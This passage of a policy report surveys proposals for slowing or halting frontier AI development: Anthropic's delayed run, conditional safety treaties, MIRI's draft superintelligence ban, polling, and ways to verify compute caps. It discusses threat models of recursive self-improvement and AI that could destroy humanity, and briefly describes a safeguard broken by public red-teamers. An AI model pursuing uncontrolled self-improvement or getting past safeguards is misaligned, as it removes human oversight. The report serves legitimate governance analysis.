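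Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. The company is continuing its smaller experiments, which will recover part of the lost time. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

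Critics say the company breaks its promises, while defenders say it does as much as it can under the circumstances. The evidence fits both views. The company delayed a training run but dropped its commitment to pause, so neither winning nor safety can be its only concern. In either case, other companies and governments cannot rely on a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes too hard to keep. Amodei writes that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

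Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's example helps much, even when the company behaves well. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other developers copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers. But he concedes that Anthropic's position at the front of the field also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate and thinks the example they set isn't worth the acceleration.

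### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

A law in one country cannot stop a company in another from taking the lead, so some researchers want a treaty to set the condition for a pause. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would let development continue unless auditors find a model too dangerous. It would cover civilian and military AI, and they say it can only work if the United States and China both join.

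The treaty would use a compute threshold to select models for closer examination, but crossing the threshold would not trigger a pause. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models, would examine each selected model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. They would assess the risks of loss of control, other malfunctions and deliberate misuse. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state where the developer operates would have to make sure development paused. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use.

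Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the institutes, which could revise it or combine it with other measures. Among earlier proposals, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach the lower figure in 29 days, so auditors would have to examine a huge number of harmless models. Reaching the higher figure in the same time would take 10,000 such chips, so auditors could concentrate on a few large companies. Because algorithms keep improving, one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would revise the threshold every couple of months, which an expert body could do but a conference of states could not.

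The harder problem is deciding what counts as unacceptable. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, points out that a model that passes a biology exam may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests tests that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial in which only some beginners get help from the model. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that a model is safe, but they accept that nobody yet knows how to do this. Their approach would therefore stop almost all frontier models and make the treaty amount to a halt, while Righetti's might let a dangerous model continue until the trial was over.

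Another weak point is who judges the models. Institutes may be able to examine a model fully only in their own country, because foreign inspectors would lack security clearance. China would then have to accept the American institute's verdict on American models, and vice versa. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. A government institute might also hesitate to stop its own country's best model during an AI race. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but states would still have to enforce the pause themselves.

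Shlomit Wagman proposes a pact between the United States and China under which neither side would gain by cheating. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs and on how they would slow AI development if one appeared. They could agree on this faster than dozens of governments could agree on a treaty and a network of institutes. But the Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the advantage that auditors would already be inside the companies, looking for warning signs before any appeared. The two proposals could be combined, with the institutes watching for the signs on Wagman's list.

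### How a trigger could fail

Suppose the two governments agree that a developer must stop using its newest model for AI research if its models improve at least twice as fast as they did in an earlier reference period. This acceleration is a sensible warning sign because it is an early symptom of recursive self-improvement.

False alarms are likely if the measurement is rough. Assume that a quarter of assessments are wrong by more than 0.5, half of them too high and half too low. A company whose true speed-up is 1.5 would then set off the alarm in one assessment out of eight. With six companies at that speed and two assessments of each a year, the governments could expect

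6 × 2 × 1/8 = 1.5 false alarms a year.

Raising the trigger to 2.5 would prevent most false alarms, but a company that had really reached 2.5 would go undetected half the time. The governments could instead require two alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, this cuts the chance of a false alarm in any given pair of assessments to 1 in 64, but it gives a company that really is too fast another six months.

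Detection can also come too late. METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic. The length of software tasks that the best models can complete has doubled about every five months. At twice that pace, it would double in about 11 weeks, so the models would handle tasks twice as long by the time the evaluators finished, and the governments would still have to discuss the result.

The two governments would probably also dispute the evidence. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied with the method, so the American government could cite 1.4 to justify continuing, while the Chinese government could cite 2 to demand a stop. China could not resolve the dispute by reading the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of the key parts. A developer could also lower its score by exaggerating its past progress, since the trigger compares its current pace with its past pace.

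The governments could address some of these problems in advance by choosing the method of analysis before they know whom it will hurt, and by letting evaluators work inside the companies all year so they don't have to start from nothing. They could also make the first pause short and automatic. If every alarm stopped the newest models at all six companies for 30 days, each company would lose about 45 days a year to false alarms, but no rival would gain from them. That is a large loss, but a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% might accept it.

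A conditional slowdown also requires a consequence when its trigger is met. In November Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, mainly because of what it expected from future models. It has since added the 14-day wait but has not stopped developing frontier models.

### What national law can do, and what needs a treaty

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and they have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so many Republicans would have to vote against their own president. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

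The most ambitious bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further than Amodei's plan. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover systems people already use. As with any other trigger, a list of traits broad enough to catch superintelligence early will also catch some ordinary products.

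In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. This is close to the fourth part of Amodei's plan, except that Amodei would let a company use the new model after a wait. Congress might compromise, for example by requiring a wait that lasts until outside testers are satisfied.

Most of these measures need no treaty to begin:

| Measure | What American law could do alone | What a treaty would add |
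|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and incident reports | Bind all developers in the United States | Let other governments see the reports |
| Outside testing and power to block training | Stop a dangerous American model | Stop a dangerous Chinese one |
| Evaluators inside companies | Require access for American evaluators | Admit foreign or international evaluators |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Slow American developers for as long as their lead lasts | Make Chinese developers wait too |
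| Limit on the industry's pace, or a pause after a warning sign | Work only briefly before rivals catch up | Hold for longer, if states can check compliance |

A rough calculation suggests that the United States could keep up the wait alone for one to three years before China caught up, if China did not slow down at all. Two 90-day waits a year would set American developers back by at most 72 days, or about 2.4 months, and Chinese models are three to seven months behind, depending on the estimate. The true period may be longer, since older models would still help American researchers during each wait, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down too. It would be shorter if AI help became much more powerful, because each wait would then set developers back further.

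Congress could therefore start with the assessments, the tests and the wait, and negotiate the rest in the meantime. California passed its law in under nine months in 2025, so a federal law by the end of 2027 is possible if Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Otherwise, supporters will probably have to wait for a new president in January 2029. A shared pause would take longer. At the pace of the test ban, it would not bind China until December 2031. That would be four years after a federal law enacted at the end of 2027, and probably after the United States had lost its lead.

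## A draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence

A wait or a conditional pause still lets companies build stronger models afterwards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, drafted a treaty that would stop work towards superintelligence altogether, possibly for decades. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Two of MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

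Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They would stop training well before models become dangerous, because nobody can predict when that will happen. They believed their treaty could have prevented superintelligence if states had adopted it in 2025, but accepted that governments lacked the political will.

### What developers could still train

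Article I of the draft forbids members to develop ASI or let anyone within their borders do so. Article II defines ASI as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the treaty limits training compute instead. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the Article IV limits without permission is trying to build ASI.

| Training run | Rule |
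|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The cap is far below what companies already use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 times the cap. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 500 times the cap. A developer could still train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, since that needs

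6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Such a model is small enough to run on a good home computer. Companies could also keep selling access to their existing larger models, though they could no longer improve them much.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set the same cap in an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), but they would also ban the possession and use of models above it. This ban would have outlawed GPT-4 eight months after its release. Regulation begins at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in MIRI's draft. The 2023 draft does not ban research, and it leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks. It would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it, even if neither had a frontier laboratory. None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft sets a condition for entry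 into force.

### Registering the chips

Governments can't enforce the cap unless they know who has the chips. Article V gives members 120 days to find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members must house these clusters in declared facilities, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely.

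Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories. This is feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. Under Article VII, inspectors check what the registered chips are doing, and owners must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check.

The figure of 16 chips comes from the time a hidden cluster would need to break the cap. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can sustain about 10¹⁵ operations a second with low-precision arithmetic, so 16 of them would need

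10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. Larger clusters are faster, and the drafters want authorities to find those first:

| Size of cluster (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach the cap | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, which are hard to hide, the target falls at about when a hidden cluster could finish a banned run. The 120 days in Article V also seem too optimistic, because the timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters.

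Registration will get harder the longer governments wait. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued for five years, roughly the time the test ban took, companies would be installing about 100 times as much new capacity as they do now.

Even a complete register would not prevent a member from openly breaking the treaty. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At the speed the drafters assume, it could reach the cap in 24 minutes and match Grok 4's training compute in about eight days. Other governments would have very little time to react if the country hosting it expelled the inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and closing the factories might extend this time to a decade or more,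 but they decided against it because people would also lose the use of existing AI.

### Why the cap needs a ban on research

Better algorithms make any fixed cap leak. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a run at the cap would be as good as one of 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP with the original algorithms. It would match a run of Grok 4's size when 3ᵗ = 500, which gives

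t = ln 500 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much compute as nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The size of the final training run is also a poor guide to how good a model is. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Much of the rest went on experiments, which can be small. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could complete about 50 runs of 10²² FLOP a year, and none would need permission.

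Article VIII therefore restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Members may not fund, teach or publish research that the treaty's technical body has prohibited. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, remains legal. If the ban slowed the improvement in algorithms from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.2, it would take 34 years instead of 5.7 before a training run at the cap could match Grok 4's.

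Each member would need an agency to punish illegal research. American and Chinese officials could also interview former AI researchers and keep track of their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, which is a manageable number to watch. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed.

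An obvious objection to the research ban is that it threatens scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the cap effective. They cite two precedents: the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to do certain genetic experiments. Neither precedent is very close. The Asilomar rules were voluntary, and regulators relaxed most of them within a decade. The Supreme Court has never fully tested the secrecy rule, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that wanted to print how a hydrogen bomb works.

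AI research is also harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A method that makes training cheaper helps a hospital with a small budget as well as a secret ASI project. Safety research can also make models more capable, as when training on human ratings, which began partly as safety research, made chatbots far more useful. The technical body would have to judge hundreds of such cases, and a cautious official would probably ban too much research.

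A newer problem is that existing models can do some of the research. The treaty lets companies keep running these models because, in August 2025, its drafters thought the models couldn't substantially speed up work on ASI. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what people use models for as well as how companies train them. Scher and colleagues describe monitoring use as more invasive and much harder.

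### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would control the treaty as the only initial members of its Executive Council. Under Article III, the council acts only when both agree. It appoints the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates monitoring. In an emergency, the director-general can tighten a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other parties to the treaty have no vote, and amendments bind them as soon as the United States and China agree. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly, and that other states would join because the treaty denies AI chips to those that stay out.

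*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same compute limits but gives power to an international agency. The agency's council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most questions by majority. Smaller states would probably find this fairer. But the United States and China would have to accept that other members could outvote them on their most valuable industry, which makes them less likely to sign.

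The vetoes in the MIRI draft are a serious weakness. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the draft encourages both countries to use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

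Monitoring on this scale would also concentrate power. Officials would know where every large cluster is, could follow researchers from job to job, and might be able to disable chips remotely. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control an obedient ASI. This is a good reason not to let a company build ASI in private, but it doesn't show that the treaty's powers are safe. The draft allows lighter inspections of sensitive sites such as military data centres, so the governments most able to abuse AI could face the least scrutiny.

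### Using force against violators

A member that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation, which the other must give within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions.

Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI may, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions" such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Members may also take these actions against states that never joined the treaty. The attacker must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons, stop once the threat has ended and not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. The attacker does not need the council's permission, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

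Critics can fairly say that letting members use force might start a war. A government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project, or pretend to. It is also implausible that China or the United States would accept a strike by the other on its territory because it had promised to. In practice, members could use force safely only against weaker states.

Scher and colleagues argue that states attack what they fear with or without a treaty, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think clear rules would deter cheats and restrain attackers. But one of their precedents is the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors left before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. The legal basis for such attacks is also weak. The UN Charter allows force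 in self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers reject extending this to a threat that may be years away. A treaty cannot remove the Charter's protection from states that have not joined it.

### What a halt would cost

The drafters accept that a halt would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting investors and giving up the American lead. They stress that people would keep today's models and developers could still build specialised tools.

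How long a halt is worth its cost depends on what ASI would achieve if it went well. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year. On the most optimistic assumption, that ASI would put an end to all death at once, a halt that removed the whole risk would cost more lives than it saved after

800 ÷ 60 ≈ 13 years.

If ASI would prevent only one death in ten, the figure is about 130 years. If the chance of extinction is 1%, these figures should be divided by ten. The comparison leaves out future generations, who would never exist after an extinction, and giving them any weight favours a longer halt. But it also assumes that the halt works perfectly. A halt that only delayed the same danger would let people die whom ASI could have saved, without lowering the risk of extinction.

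### How the treaty would end

The MIRI treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments could prevent misuse. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough.

A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but must first remove or disable all its registered chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build ASI, it could face Protective Actions. These terms would deter a small country from leaving. But neither the United States nor China would dismantle its data centres to regain the freedom to use them, so if either wanted to leave, it would probably break the treaty instead.

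Finke looks at the ending more closely, assuming a similar cap on training. The paper surveys nine agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main nuclear treaties and the Paris Agreement, and finds that none sets criteria for ending it completely. They mostly say how a member may leave. Finke therefore compares ways to decide when states could raise the cap:

| What would allow a higher cap | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
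|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events cited by a member | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that states set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

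Progress in safety and preparedness reflects the risk best, but nobody knows how to define a sufficient amount. Finke describes a safeguard that people spent about 3,000 hours trying to break without anyone getting the model to give harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded within five days. Under a treaty that relied on the first test, the safeguard would have counted as secure.

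Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any state that wanted to resume the race could therefore refuse both the conditions and the extension. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely, even after the danger had passed. Finke's version seems easier to sign, but it would give researchers at most seven years.

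Members could withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened their vital interests. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt data centre will take 12. A member that gave notice on the day construction started would be free to train by the time the outsider's data centre was ready, and it would already have data centres of its own. With the 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft, the member could remain bound for eight months after the outsider had begun training.

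The four-month notice period suits a cap near the size of today's largest runs. Under MIRI's much lower cap, 1,000 H100s could finish a run of the maximum size in 12 days, and an outsider could probably install that many in an existing building within weeks. By Finke's reasoning, four months would then be too long. A short notice period also helps a member that wants to leave so it can race, since the others would have only four months to change its mind.

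### What could begin now

Scher and colleagues separate what governments could start immediately from the treaty itself. The main items are:

| Could begin at once | Needs preparation first |
|---|---|
| Tracking AI chips and smuggling routes | Chips that securely report how people use them, which may take two to five years to develop |
| AI hotlines between the United States and China | Secure facilities for relocated clusters |
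| Confidential reports from AI laboratories to their governments | Trained inspectors and tested methods |
| Shared standards for testing whether models could help make biological weapons | Exact definitions of AI chips and restricted research |
| Trial inspections using satellite images | Binding limits on training |

The drafters also ask governments to commit to not building secret data centres in the meantime, a commitment that would require no money to begin. They envisage the two powers first making joint declarations, then exchanging information, then testing inspections and finally agreeing a binding treaty, but they give no dates. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have not announced any joint tracking of chips, which belongs to the first.

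MIRI's *Summary* responds to doubts about political will by noting that governments often lack it until a crisis or public pressure suddenly creates it. A crisis would help most if the treaty's details were already worked out. Even so, a binding halt by December 2031, which assumes the test ban's pace, may be optimistic for a treaty with inspections as intrusive as those for chemical weapons.

### Public support for a halt

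Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but fewer want to rule out superintelligence forever. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half felt the same about competing with China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Bryson Gillette study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

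Support for a ban depends heavily on the wording. Common Dreams reported a September 2026 Data for Progress poll in which 68% of likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, backed the Sanders and Casar proposal to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that only 30% of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be built. The statement covered in that article, like the MIRI draft, would eventually allow superintelligence, once scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

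Conditional limits of this kind are more popular. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, reports that 82% of likely voters think companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Both organisations campaign for AI safety, which may have influenced their questions. Even so, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters prefer measures for safe deployment to an outright ban.

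These results suggest that a halt is less politically hopeless than its opponents say, but voters who support a pause could still object to specific terms, such as Chinese inspectors approving American training runs or prison sentences for publishing an algorithm. Polls on limiting AI are also scarce outside the United States and Britain, and a halt would need China's consent as much as America's.

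## Checking that states keep to a limit on AI training

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a cap on training if the other could secretly exceed it. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity, and few firms can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that, besides TSMC and ASML, the industry depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the fast memory in AI chips. Training data and algorithms are much harder to control, since anyone can copy them onto a hard drive.

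*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitor's work into two jobs, checking that states use their declared chips as they claim and making sure that nobody has a large undeclared stock. The second is harder because a state can show the chips it has more easily than it can prove that it has no others.

### How small a cluster could break the cap?

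A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, after

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 29,000 days. A cluster of 1,000 chips would therefore need 29 days. Other proposals set the cap as high as 10²⁷ FLOP, and a hidden cluster would take much longer to reach it:

| Cap (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
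|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

To enforce the lowest cap, a monitor must be able to find a cluster of 1,000 chips, which draws about one megawatt, in less than a month. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could focus on clusters of 10,000 chips or more. Anyone cheating with fewer chips would have to keep the secret for longer, since 100 chips would need 290 days to reach even the lowest cap.

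### The methods and their lead times

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and groups them by the cooperation they need. Some work without the other state's consent, some need its permission and some need special hardware. The lead times below assume a serious effort by governments and chip firms, and come mainly from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

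| Method | What it can detect | What it may expose | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | New chips that go missing | Buyers and order sizes | Trade data now, a chip registry within a year |
| Declarations of data centres | Sites and uses that don't match the owner's account | Locations and customers | Now |
| Satellite and electricity data | Large undeclared sites | Little | Now |
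| Inspections | Missing or extra chips | Site layout, military work | Now |
| Devices attached to chips or networks | Undeclared work on known chips | Data passing between chips | Several months to three years |
| Meters built into new chips | The same, more precisely | A record of all the chip's work | Five and a half to eight years |
| Re-running parts of a training run | False training records | The model, code and data | After more research |
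| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Anything that insiders know | Anything that insiders know | Now |

### Following the chips

Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory and track them to registered data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret sites, because only a small share of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to hold AI chips. Armies may object to revealing where their chips are, though Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

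The main gap is the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. It has found the buildings that house just 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 1,000 clusters of 1,000 chips.

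Declarations would narrow this gap. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. Companies that run their own chips would have to start reporting too. Even an incomplete declaration helps, because if every legal cluster must be listed, an unlisted one is itself a violation, and inspectors who find it don't have to work out what its owner was training.

### Looking for undeclared sites

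Satellites can search a country without its permission, but they are reliable only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres stand out because of their cooling towers, while a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

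Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres are unusual in drawing nearly the same power day and night, but cold stores and telephone exchanges do too. The check also depends on the power company handing over its records, which it probably won't do in a country that is cheating.

Satellites are therefore well suited to checking a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, which 10,000 chips would need most of a year to reach. They would probably miss a 1,000-chip cluster, which could break MIRI's cap in a month. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

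### Counting by sample

Inspectors are much better at noticing that chips have left a declared site. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them. Each chip that inspectors pick from the register at random has a 99.9% chance of being where it should be. If they check 3,000 chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A few thousand checks could reveal the loss of a cluster that satellites would miss, as long as each chip has an identity that is hard to fake. This is a strong reason to register chips early, since the method only covers registered chips.

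The check also has to come in time. Inspectors who visited every three months might not discover the gap until after a 29-day run had finished. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves cameras in nuclear plants between visits, and Scher and Thiergart suggest the same for data centres. The agency also checks the design of a new plant during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

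### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors can count chips but cannot see what the chips are computing, so several proposals include attaching measuring devices to them. Power meters are the simplest. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings are a weak check on hidden computing by themselves, but a much better one when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

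Other devices would record or limit traffic on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic so that both sides can check it later, though the design is still only schematic. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast a group of, for example, 128 chips can exchange data with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little traffic, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, because the chips in a run constantly send each other updates to the model.

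Harack and colleagues think governments could design, build and install external devices in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a secure processor that fits alongside existing chips, and another year to produce and install it. The longer estimate seems more realistic. Baker and colleagues expect that precise checks might need one device per chip, which means millions of devices. Each government would also want to be sure that the other had not hidden spying equipment in them.

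Meters built into the chips would be more precise but much slower to introduce. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the company designed the counter to help find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the count. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and four more years for them to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and January 2035. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, instead of waiting for them to wear out, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

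Chips could also help prove where they are. A server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But Scher and Thiergart say that a chip that keeps its secret key safe from a determined government is at least two years away.

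This research has received very little funding. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, about the price of 130 H100s, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for similar work in 2025. Government funding might therefore shorten some of the lead times.

### Checking the record of a training run

A developer could prove what it trained by letting a monitor repeat small parts of the training. The developer's computers would regularly save copies of the model and record which data they used. They would also send the monitor a short code for each copy. The code would reveal nothing about the model, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The monitor would then pick a few parts of the training at random, repeat them on trusted computers and check that the results match the saved copies.

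The monitor would also add up the computing time. If a site has 10,000 chips and the declared work explains 95% of what they could have done, the rest is equal to 500 chips working full time. They would need

29,000 ÷ 500 = 58 days

to reach MIRI's cap. With the same 5% error across a million chips, the unexplained part would be equal to 50,000 chips, which could reach the cap in 14 hours if a state managed to combine them. Small errors matter a great deal under a cap this low. Baker and colleagues accordingly think that external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share.

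Ansari thinks checking training records in this way still needs research. The checks also need a neutral site, because a developer will not hand its model to a foreign government. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both governments would build and guard, where the developer's files could be checked and only a verdict released. Parts of the technology exist. In a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute used chips with built-in confidentiality features to run safety tests without the participants exposing their data to each other. But researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of chips from leading companies, and a state would have far more resources to do so.

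### People who might talk

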